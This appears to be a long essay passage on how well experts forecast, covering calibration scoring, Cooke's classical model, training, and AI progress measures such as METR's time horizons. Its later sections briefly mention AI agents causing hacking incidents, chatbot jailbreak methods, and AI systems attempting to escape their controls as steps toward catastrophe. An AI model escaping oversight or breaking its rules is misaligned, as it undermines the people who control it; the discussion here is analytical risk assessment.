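| Cost of a product next year | One year | A lot, and a trend rule is available for comparison |
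| Cost of a product in 20 years | 20 years | Very little, with one or two answers in a career |
| Date of a new kind of invention | Unknown | Little, especially if the definition is vague |

Without a written forecast, researchers can easily decide that a surprising result was no surprise, or that something went wrong with the equipment. This can limit learning even in the first row, which looks like the best place to acquire skill. Researchers could fix this with little effort by writing down the expected size of an effect before each experiment. DellaVigna and Pope sent every expert a personal comparison of forecasts and results, and they suspect, but didn't test, that regular feedback of this kind would improve accuracy.

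Repeated forecasting alone may not make people more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but that repeat forecasters in general were not. The panel may have learned more from practice, or it may have attracted better forecasters from the start.

In engineering, short-range cost forecasts are the easiest to turn into a scored record. An engineer who forecasts the costs of 20 components every year will have 200 results after ten years, and can compare each one with Moore's law. The costs of components in the same product tend to move together, so these are worth fewer than 200 independent tests, but still many more than most experts ever get. The record would be a weaker guide to the engineer's 20-year forecasts, because one-year forecasts mostly require knowledge of contracts, material prices and factories already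 under construction, while the cost in 20 years may depend on a design nobody has thought of yet.

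## Which experts forecast best, and can they be identified in advance?

An engineer with 200 scored cost forecasts can show a client how accurate those forecasts were. Most specialists have no such record, so clients usually choose them by reputation.

### Do experts know who the best experts are?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation is a good guide to performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in health, biosecurity and ecology. After briefly describing their training and experience, participants privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on a test. The test had five to ten questions from their field, with answers the researchers had found in databases, unpublished results and similar sources.

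The participants largely agreed about who would do well. The correlation between people's self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. People with more years of experience got higher ratings.

But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation ranged across workshops from 0.39 in favour of the highly rated experts to 0.22 against them, and none was statistically significant. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, though, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Weighted by workshop size, the six correlations average about 0.18 in favour of the highly rated experts. If that is the true figure, reputation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

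After the first round of answers, the participants saw one another's estimates, and most of them discussed the differences before answering again in private. Average accuracy improved substantially in all six workshops. Nobody had told the participants the right answers, so they were learning from their colleagues. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's first answers, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group, because that person's second answers might have improved too. The questions were also about existing facts, which are usually easier to estimate than future events.

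Citation counts are no better a guide to who will forecast well. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes an earlier study that gave more weight to experts whom other scientists cited more, and the combined estimates were very poorly calibrated. Similarly, highly cited researchers in the key-pressing study forecast less accurately than others.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

How experts think may predict their accuracy better than how well known they are. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock gave experts a questionnaire about their style of reasoning. It asked, for example, whether they disliked questions that could be answered in many ways, whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right, and whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs, terms Tetlock took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

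Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and at least as good at assigning higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Thinking style predicted accuracy better than education, years of experience or political ideology did. Foxes still did worse than the best statistical models.

The difference between foxes and hedgehogs was largest inside their own specialties, where a client would least want it. Foxes forecast somewhat better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse, especially on long-range questions. Tetlock's explanation is that a hedgehog who knows a lot about a country can find more evidence for a favourite theory, and so becomes more certain of it. Learning more may therefore make an expert with one big idea a worse forecaster.

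When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many detailed ways that events could unfold, the foxes took so many of these scenarios seriously that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%.

The questionnaire would also be hard to use to choose an expert. Tetlock's participants had no reason to misrepresent their views, but a consultant who wants a contract can easily claim to see both sides of every question. The results are averages across groups of political experts, and many individual hedgehogs must have forecast better than many foxes.

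### Scoring experts before relying on them

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people in a group is to test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke had developed a method for this in the 1980s, which he calls the classical model. Volcanologists used it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate which foods cause the most disease.

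The method has five steps:

1. An analyst collects calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
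3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, and how informative the expert's ranges are. Narrow ranges are more informative than wide ones.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores and turns the products into weights that add up to 100%. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The experts answer the questions that the client cares about, and the analyst averages their probabilities using the weights.

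The calibration score depends on where the true answers fall. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let $p_i$ be these expected shares, $s_i$ the shares that the expert actually got, and $N$ the number of questions. The analyst calculates

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

$D$ is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $D$ at least this large by chance, so higher is better.

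In this invented example, two experts answer 20 calibration questions:

| | Perfect calibration | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Truth between middle and high | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Truth above the high value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.026 |
| Information score | | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Product | | 0.66 | 0.04 |
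| Weight | | 94% | 6% |

Expert B's ranges are about half as wide as Expert A's, which doubles B's information score. But B's ranges miss the true value seven times in 20 instead of the expected two, which cuts B's calibration score to about a thirtieth of A's. Overconfident experts therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrower ranges.

Suppose the client then asks how likely a dam is to need major repairs within ten years. A says 20% and B says 60%. Equal weights give 40%, while the performance weights give $0.94 \times 20\% + 0.06 \times 60\%$, or about 22%.

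Step 5 averages probabilities because this keeps each expert's range possible in the combined forecast. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges would instead give 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely.

Colson and Cooke describe a case from the Great Lakes, where ocean-going ships have brought in invasive species. Nine specialists estimated the damage to fishing and other uses of the lakes. They also answered 13 calibration questions on figures such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, which government agencies had not yet published. Their calibration scores ranged from almost zero to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight, at 65% and 35%. Weighting all nine equally would have given similar middle estimates but ranges 34% wider on average.

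### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weighting experts by their performance scored better than weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies from before 2006, though equal weights could save a panel a lot of work. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the weighting model's own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Performance weights therefore need to be tested on new cases.

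Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 later studies with 530 experts. They set the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every such split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They gave narrower ranges but slightly worse calibration, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. Neither figure is a cause for concern, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

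Asking experts for ranges produced most of the gain in the accuracy of single-number forecasts. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle values, had a typical error 1.46 times that of equally weighted probabilities and 1.65 times that of performance-weighted ones. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting. Even that may be an overestimate, because the comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

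One question in the studies shows why ranges help. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533 because some guesses were far too high, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200.

It's also possible that the best expert in a panel was just lucky. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, an earlier draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), tested this by shuffling each panel's answers at random, so that a "scrambled expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences between experts were luck, real panels would look like scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher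 than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. So some experts are better calibrated than others, at least across one set of questions answered at about the same time.

Experts seem to differ mostly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that whether an expert's middle value was too high or too low depended mainly on the question, while whether the range contained the truth depended more on the expert. Agreement with colleagues was not a reliable sign of accuracy, because the experts who agreed most with the others tended to be the better ones in well-calibrated panels and the worse ones in poorly calibrated panels.

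There are several objections to performance weights:

- Ten calibration questions, a common number, can't separate experts reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two in ten, and so of looking fine. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that it takes 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. It also cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as other weights, or only slightly worse.
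- The weights can be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with three questions left out each time. Seven of the experts had a weight of 100% in some versions and zero in others.
- The score treats the questions as independent. If one unexpected drought affects five of the answers, an expert who didn't foresee it makes one mistake but gets five misses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.
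- Other methods may be better. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reanalysed the 45 early studies with the logarithmic score, and a Bayesian way of combining the experts beat the classical model more often than not.

The hardest objection to answer is that experts' accuracy on calibration questions may not carry over to the questions the client wants answered. Researchers later learned the answers to the client's questions in only two of the 45 early studies. In the Great Lakes case, the calibration questions concerned statistics that would soon be published, while some of the client's questions asked what the lakes would have been like if no ship had ever brought in an invasive species, which nobody can check.

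Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the main studies supporting it, so independent tests would carry more weight. But the objections are mostly reasons to use more calibration questions and to distrust small differences between experts. They don't justify trusting experts who do very badly. Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 2019 draft had a calibration score above 0.05, although the clients had presumably considered all of them worth consulting.

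### Can training make experts better forecasters?

A client who can't find a good forecaster might be able to train one. In the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability judgment or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught volunteers, among other things, to start from the frequency of similar events and to average several estimates. In each of four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained volunteers. A typical score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.18 and 0.19.

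This is strong evidence that training works for volunteers, because they were randomly assigned to receive it or not. The evidence on practice is weaker. Volunteers who answered more questions were more accurate, but they chose how many to answer, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

Nobody seems to have run the same training trial with specialists forecasting in their own field. Training might help them more than it helped the volunteers if it corrected the kind of overconfidence that the COVID-19 experts showed, but it might help less if they already think in probabilities, as epidemiologists do. The closest evidence is from Burgman and colleagues, whose specialists gave better answers to the same questions after discussion. This doesn't show that they would do better on new questions.

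### How to choose an expert

The best evidence of how well an expert will forecast is a record of scored forecasts on similar questions. Tetlock reports that about 70% of the superforecasters in one year of the Good Judgment Project remained superforecasters the next year, although working in strong teams may have helped them. Similarity matters because experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Colson and Cooke advise against calibration questions about general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, because performance on them doesn't predict how well experts will do in their own field. A client should also compare the expert's scores with those a base rate or a simple formula would have earned on the same questions.

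A client can build a short forecasting record for experts who don't have one by asking each for ranges on about 20 questions that will be answered within months. That many questions is enough to detect serious overconfidence but not to rank two good experts. If several experts score about equally well, averaging their probabilities is safer than choosing the one with a slightly better score.

When there is no time for a test, the client can use Kahneman and Klein's two conditions to judge whether the expert could have learned to make this kind of forecast. The client can ask how many similar forecasts the expert has made, how soon the outcomes were known, and whether the expert also heard about cases that someone else handled or rejected. A volcanologist who has watched one volcano every day for 15 years has had a good chance to learn what precedes its small eruptions, but almost no chance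 to learn what precedes a large one that happens every few centuries.

Confidence and rank are the least useful criteria. Gruning and Krueger note that confidence goes with accuracy in kind environments, but a client who knows that the environment is kind already has a better reason to trust the expert. In other environments, confidence can mislead. Rank may help a little, if the correlation of about 0.18 from the workshops is right. It can break a tie between two volcanologists with equal experience of the same volcano, but it shouldn't outweigh a junior colleague's better record.

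## Do AI forecasting questions have the features that make expertise pay?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared the task of predicting when AI would match human thinking with the features that Shanteau had linked to good and poor expert performance. These features include whether the task is repeated and whether experts get feedback. The paper concluded that experts were unlikely to predict this well.

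### Dates for human-level AI

People expect some errors in AI predictions, and this was the only one of Shanteau's ten features that clearly favoured the experts. The lack of feedback worried Armstrong and Sotala most. Nobody had ever built a human-level AI, so experts had no past cases to learn from, and most would never find out whether their predicted date was right.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs an insight. People can forecast grind reasonably well. Video games often come out late, but studios' estimates are rarely absurd, even though the work is creative. Insights are much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what the proof has to establish. Nobody in 2012 could even list the insights that human-level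 AI would require.

Many forecasters argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. This assumes that building AI takes only steady work, and Armstrong and Sotala object that these forecasters often did not show that no new insight was needed.

Experts could still improve their odds of an accurate forecast by splitting the problem into parts, fitting a model to existing data, or making interim predictions and checking them. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of forecasters did none of these things.

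This argument is strong for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but much weaker for forecasts that can be checked next month. The argument doesn't depend on how accurate past predictions were.

### An error in the evidence

Armstrong and Sotala also tested their argument on data. The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He and Sotala compared the 62 they classed as expert predictions with the 33 they classed as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. The two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both resembled 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

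This comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The dataset recorded how each person had reached their prediction, not whether they were an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", which Grace takes to mean that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on an expert's opinion. Exactly 62 predictions had this label. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

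Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ, though this doesn't show that any of them is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are probably more likely to work on it, so the first group may have been optimistic before gaining any expertise. Even without the faulty column, the table supports one of the original findings. AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away as one 10 to 25 years away, so they can't all have known something reliable about the date.

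### Five kinds of question

People ask AI specialists to forecast more than when human-level AI will arrive. The table shows how five kinds of question rate on the features that mattered in other fields.

| Question | Valid cues | Feedback | Similar past cases | Stability of the process | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a planned experiment or training run | Strong | Hours to months, usually a number | Many small runs, few very large ones | Fairly high within a project | A great deal |
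| Benchmark score months ahead | Strong while the trend lasts | Months, usually a number | Dozens of models | Moderate | Scores of unreleased models |
| Date of a broad capability | Weak | Years or decades, often disputed | Few | Low | Some, mostly about the next year |
| Effects on jobs and the economy | Moderate | Months to years, with unclear causes | Some, none very close | Low | Divided between AI companies and employers |
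| Catastrophic harm | Weak | None until it happens | None on that scale | Low | Some, about incidents and safeguards |

Among AI forecasting questions, those about the results of experiments and training runs (in which a model learns from data) are the most like weather forecasting. A team usually tries an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, so it has earlier results to extrapolate from. Methods change little within a project, and staff see results that nobody else does. Researchers get less practice at forecasting the largest runs, because a company does only a few of them and each may use a new scale or method. They also learn less from fast results if, like most scientists, they don't write down a forecast first.

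Earlier scores on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, are good cues for predicting later ones, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right. Dozens of models provide past cases, but these aren't independent, because one new training method can raise many companies' scores at once. The process that produces the scores is stable only until models approach the maximum score or companies change their methods. Staff at AI companies have an advantage because they have tested models that the public hasn't seen.

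Forecasters have only weak cues for when AI will reach a broad capability, such as doing most office work, because nobody knows what is still missing. Earlier milestones, such as beating people at chess, were much narrower. Budgets, methods and laws can change in the years before the outcome is known, and people may then disagree about whether AI has reached the capability. Staff at AI companies know what their company plans to train next year, but not when someone will have a new idea.

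Forecasters of AI's effects on jobs and the economy can use wages, hiring and the history of earlier technologies, but none of those technologies closely resembles AI. Employment figures come out regularly, but they don't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or a recession. Firms, unions and governments also respond to AI as it spreads.

Knowing what AI can do is only part of what it takes to forecast which jobs it will automate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a model that can do eight-hour tasks in a test can't automate every job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An AI researcher, a labour economist and a hospital manager would each know a different part of what the forecast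 requires.

Questions about catastrophic harm have the fewest of the features that help experts forecast accurately. Nobody has seen a case on that scale, and the process that could cause one changes with every new model and safeguard. Smaller incidents offer some cues, and companies know more than outsiders about those incidents and their own safeguards.

### What AI specialists have to learn from

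AI has become a better subject for forecasting since Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Much recent progress seems to come from steady work, and some measures of it follow smooth trends. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its results for models released between 2019 and early 2025 much better than a straight line did. AI researchers also see far more results than most of the professionals on Shanteau's list of poor performers do.

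A layperson can extend a smooth trend as well as an AI researcher can, just as a simple trend rule can forecast battery costs. Specialists have an advantage over simple extrapolation only if they know when the trend is about to change.

The best evidence that they might know comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks examining its internal data in 2026. Anthropic tracks progress with a single index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models in that analysis were better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

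Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. An Anthropic employee with the unreleased scores could have forecast the next public model much better than an equally knowledgeable outsider.

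Private information of this kind probably loses value quickly, as stock analysts' news about a company does. The makers of an unreleased model know what the public will see in a few months, but they learn much less from it about the models of 2030.

Staff can also misread what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. After seeing the internal data, METR's researchers found no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but they said that they weren't confident in this conclusion and that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed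 several times during the study.

Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A trend whose slope moved

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks and records their times, then has each model attempt every task about six times. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

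$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

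Forecasting the time horizon requires choosing which past models to include. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it will be $h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$, where $h_0$ is today's value. METR (2026) gave three doubling times in its January 2026 revision, each from a different starting year. The table applies them to the horizon of about 5.3 hours that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

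| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast one year later | Forecast two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the three forecasts, all from the same chart, range from less than two working weeks to about nine months of work. A specialist who knew which period best predicted the future would have a large advantage over someone who didn't.

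In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes facing this choice at the start of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Since the recent trend might have been faster, the forecaster chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

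That looks like a sharp acceleration, but the measurement is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon ranges from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the time horizon had not grown since Opus 4.5, and at the high end it had doubled more than three times in under three months.

Part of the change in slope may also come from the tasks. When METR replaced some tasks and added others in January 2026, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, so the exact January values are out of date.

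A minute of human time may not be a consistent unit of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, released in 2024, at about five or six minutes, and by the end of that year the best model had passed 30. The fast trend since 2024 may therefore be partly due to models crossing the range where difficulty barely rises.

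The acceleration still appears real despite these doubts. METR's range for the doubling time was 162 to 223 days for the full series on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days since 2023 on the new ones, so the two ranges don't quite overlap. Anthropic's separate index also sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. Four months is a sensible working estimate, but past changes in the estimate justify a wide range around it.

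By May 2026, models were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Although the forecaster was predicting a precisely defined quantity less than a year ahead, the original tasks could no longer show whether the median forecast of 24 hours was right.

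In November, METR released harder, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models kept improving on tasks a computer can check but lagged on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they rated newer models' attempts "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

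### Moving targets

The time horizon is one of the better-defined measures in AI, but many other tests lasted only a short time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have forecast the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Forecasters can't predict benchmark scores for models several years away if nobody has yet written tests hard enough for those models. When new benchmarks replace old ones, experience with one gives only limited practice for forecasting the next.

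Forecasters also have to decide which past period to treat as normal. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the later acceleration was a return to an earlier rate. Specialists disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI and rules out faster growth in computing power as a cause. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two accounts imply different forecasts because a company can't increase its spending at the same rate indefinitely.

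Even a numerical threshold can leave the outcome in dispute. Anthropic has promised extra safeguards once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe it had reached this point. METR estimated that the speedup in October was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and Ajeya Cotra, writing about her METR colleagues' study, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have reached the threshold. A forecaster who had given a 70% chance of this happening by October would have had no agreed outcome to score the forecast against.

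The phrase "a two-hour task" is ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

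Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A common method of estimating time horizons from benchmark scores gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His 16-minute figure includes an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, so the ratio is debatable, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may therefore be poor at forecasting how well AI does useful work.

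Critics of the time horizon had expected something like this. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability. These objections are reasons not to read the trend as a forecast of what will happen to jobs, but they matter less for forecasting METR's next measurement.

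People's decisions can change the outcome as well. After AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The date of the next major capability depends partly on which side prevails, and training in machine learning doesn't prepare anyone to forecast that. Forecasters can make the date conditional on no government restricting training, but then the forecast may never be tested, as with Mearsheimer's forecast about Europe.

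### Events without a precedent

In the weeks after METR's report, several AI safety specialists gave alarming short-term warnings, which Mother Jones collected in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that his view was an outlier. Most of the same community expected such risks to be a few years away, and many of the premises are hotly contested.

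Christiano's warning has a deadline, which most such warnings lack. But "reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%, and six months without the predicted event would be consistent with either.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that even an exact estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction would not be good enough to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar events, as an insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does. Neither is available for this risk, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. We can't tell whose judgment is good, because a record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill with extremely rare events.

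Large errors in forecasts of rare disasters are hard to detect from a forecaster's record or score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance when the true chance of each is 0.1%. Even if 1% were right, there would be a 37% chance that none of the disasters happened ($0.99^{100}$), so a record with no disasters barely distinguishes the two probabilities. The tenfold error would worsen the forecaster's expected Brier score by only about 0.00008.

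A defender of such forecasts can reply that any event is unprecedented if we describe it in enough detail. A simple model predicted Supreme Court decisions although every case is unique, and specialists forecast nuclear proliferation well from very few past cases. A government also has to judge the risk even without a number, because taking no precautions means acting as if the risk were small.

This reply shows that specialists may know something useful about catastrophic risk, but not that anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. The proliferation specialists were forecasting something that a few countries had already done and three more later did. For AI, the best available substitute for such precedents is to split the forecast of a catastrophe into smaller questions, such as whether a system will try to escape its controls, whether it will succeed, and whether anyone will stop it in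 time.

Errors accumulate over such a chain. A forecaster who splits the catastrophe into five steps and typically misjudges the chance of each by a factor of two will typically be off by a factor of about five overall if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 32 if they all go the same way. Forecasters can at least practice on the early steps. A security researcher who tests AI agents may see many attempted escapes in a year and could write down a probability before each test. Nobody gets to practice forecasting the last step, from an escaped system to a disaster that kills very large numbers of people.

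## Have AI specialists forecast better where the conditions are better?

If AI resembles other fields, AI specialists should be better than other people at forecasting the results of experiments and next year's benchmark scores, but no better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive or judging the risk of a disaster. Testing this requires comparing their forecasts with those of other people who answered the same questions or with a simple rule, and preferably with both.

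Few scored AI forecasts have both:

| What people forecast | Specialists | Others who answered | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI methods worked better | 25 researchers | None | Coin toss |
| AI milestones, forecast in 2022 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | No change, or a trend line |
| Best time horizon by the end of 2026 | Expert panel | Superforecasters and the public | Trend line |
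| Score on hard coding problems in 2026 | Expert panel | No published median | No change |
| Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025 | 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals | None | No change |
| Narrow AI milestones, forecast in 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | None | Overall frequency |

These results are too few to tell whether AI specialists have an advantage where feedback is fast, but they show how well some specialists forecast and where a simple rule would have done as well.

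### Which of two methods works better?

AI specialists should be best at forecasting experiments, because they learn the results quickly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from recent AI papers, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Forecasters read a description of each method, without the results, and predicted which had won on more of the source paper's benchmarks.

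The forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, with five judging the pairs on each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. A majority of the five chose correctly on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best researchers, one per topic, together got 60% right. But they picked these people by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guessed nine pairs by coin toss, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so 60% is no sign of skill.

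Each researcher's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time, slightly more than chance would produce. Five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. So the researchers seem to have shared some ideas about what makes a method promising, but those ideas didn't help them pick the better methods.

With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of the majority vote could be anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds. Wen and colleagues also chose challenging pairs and didn't ask laypeople to judge them.

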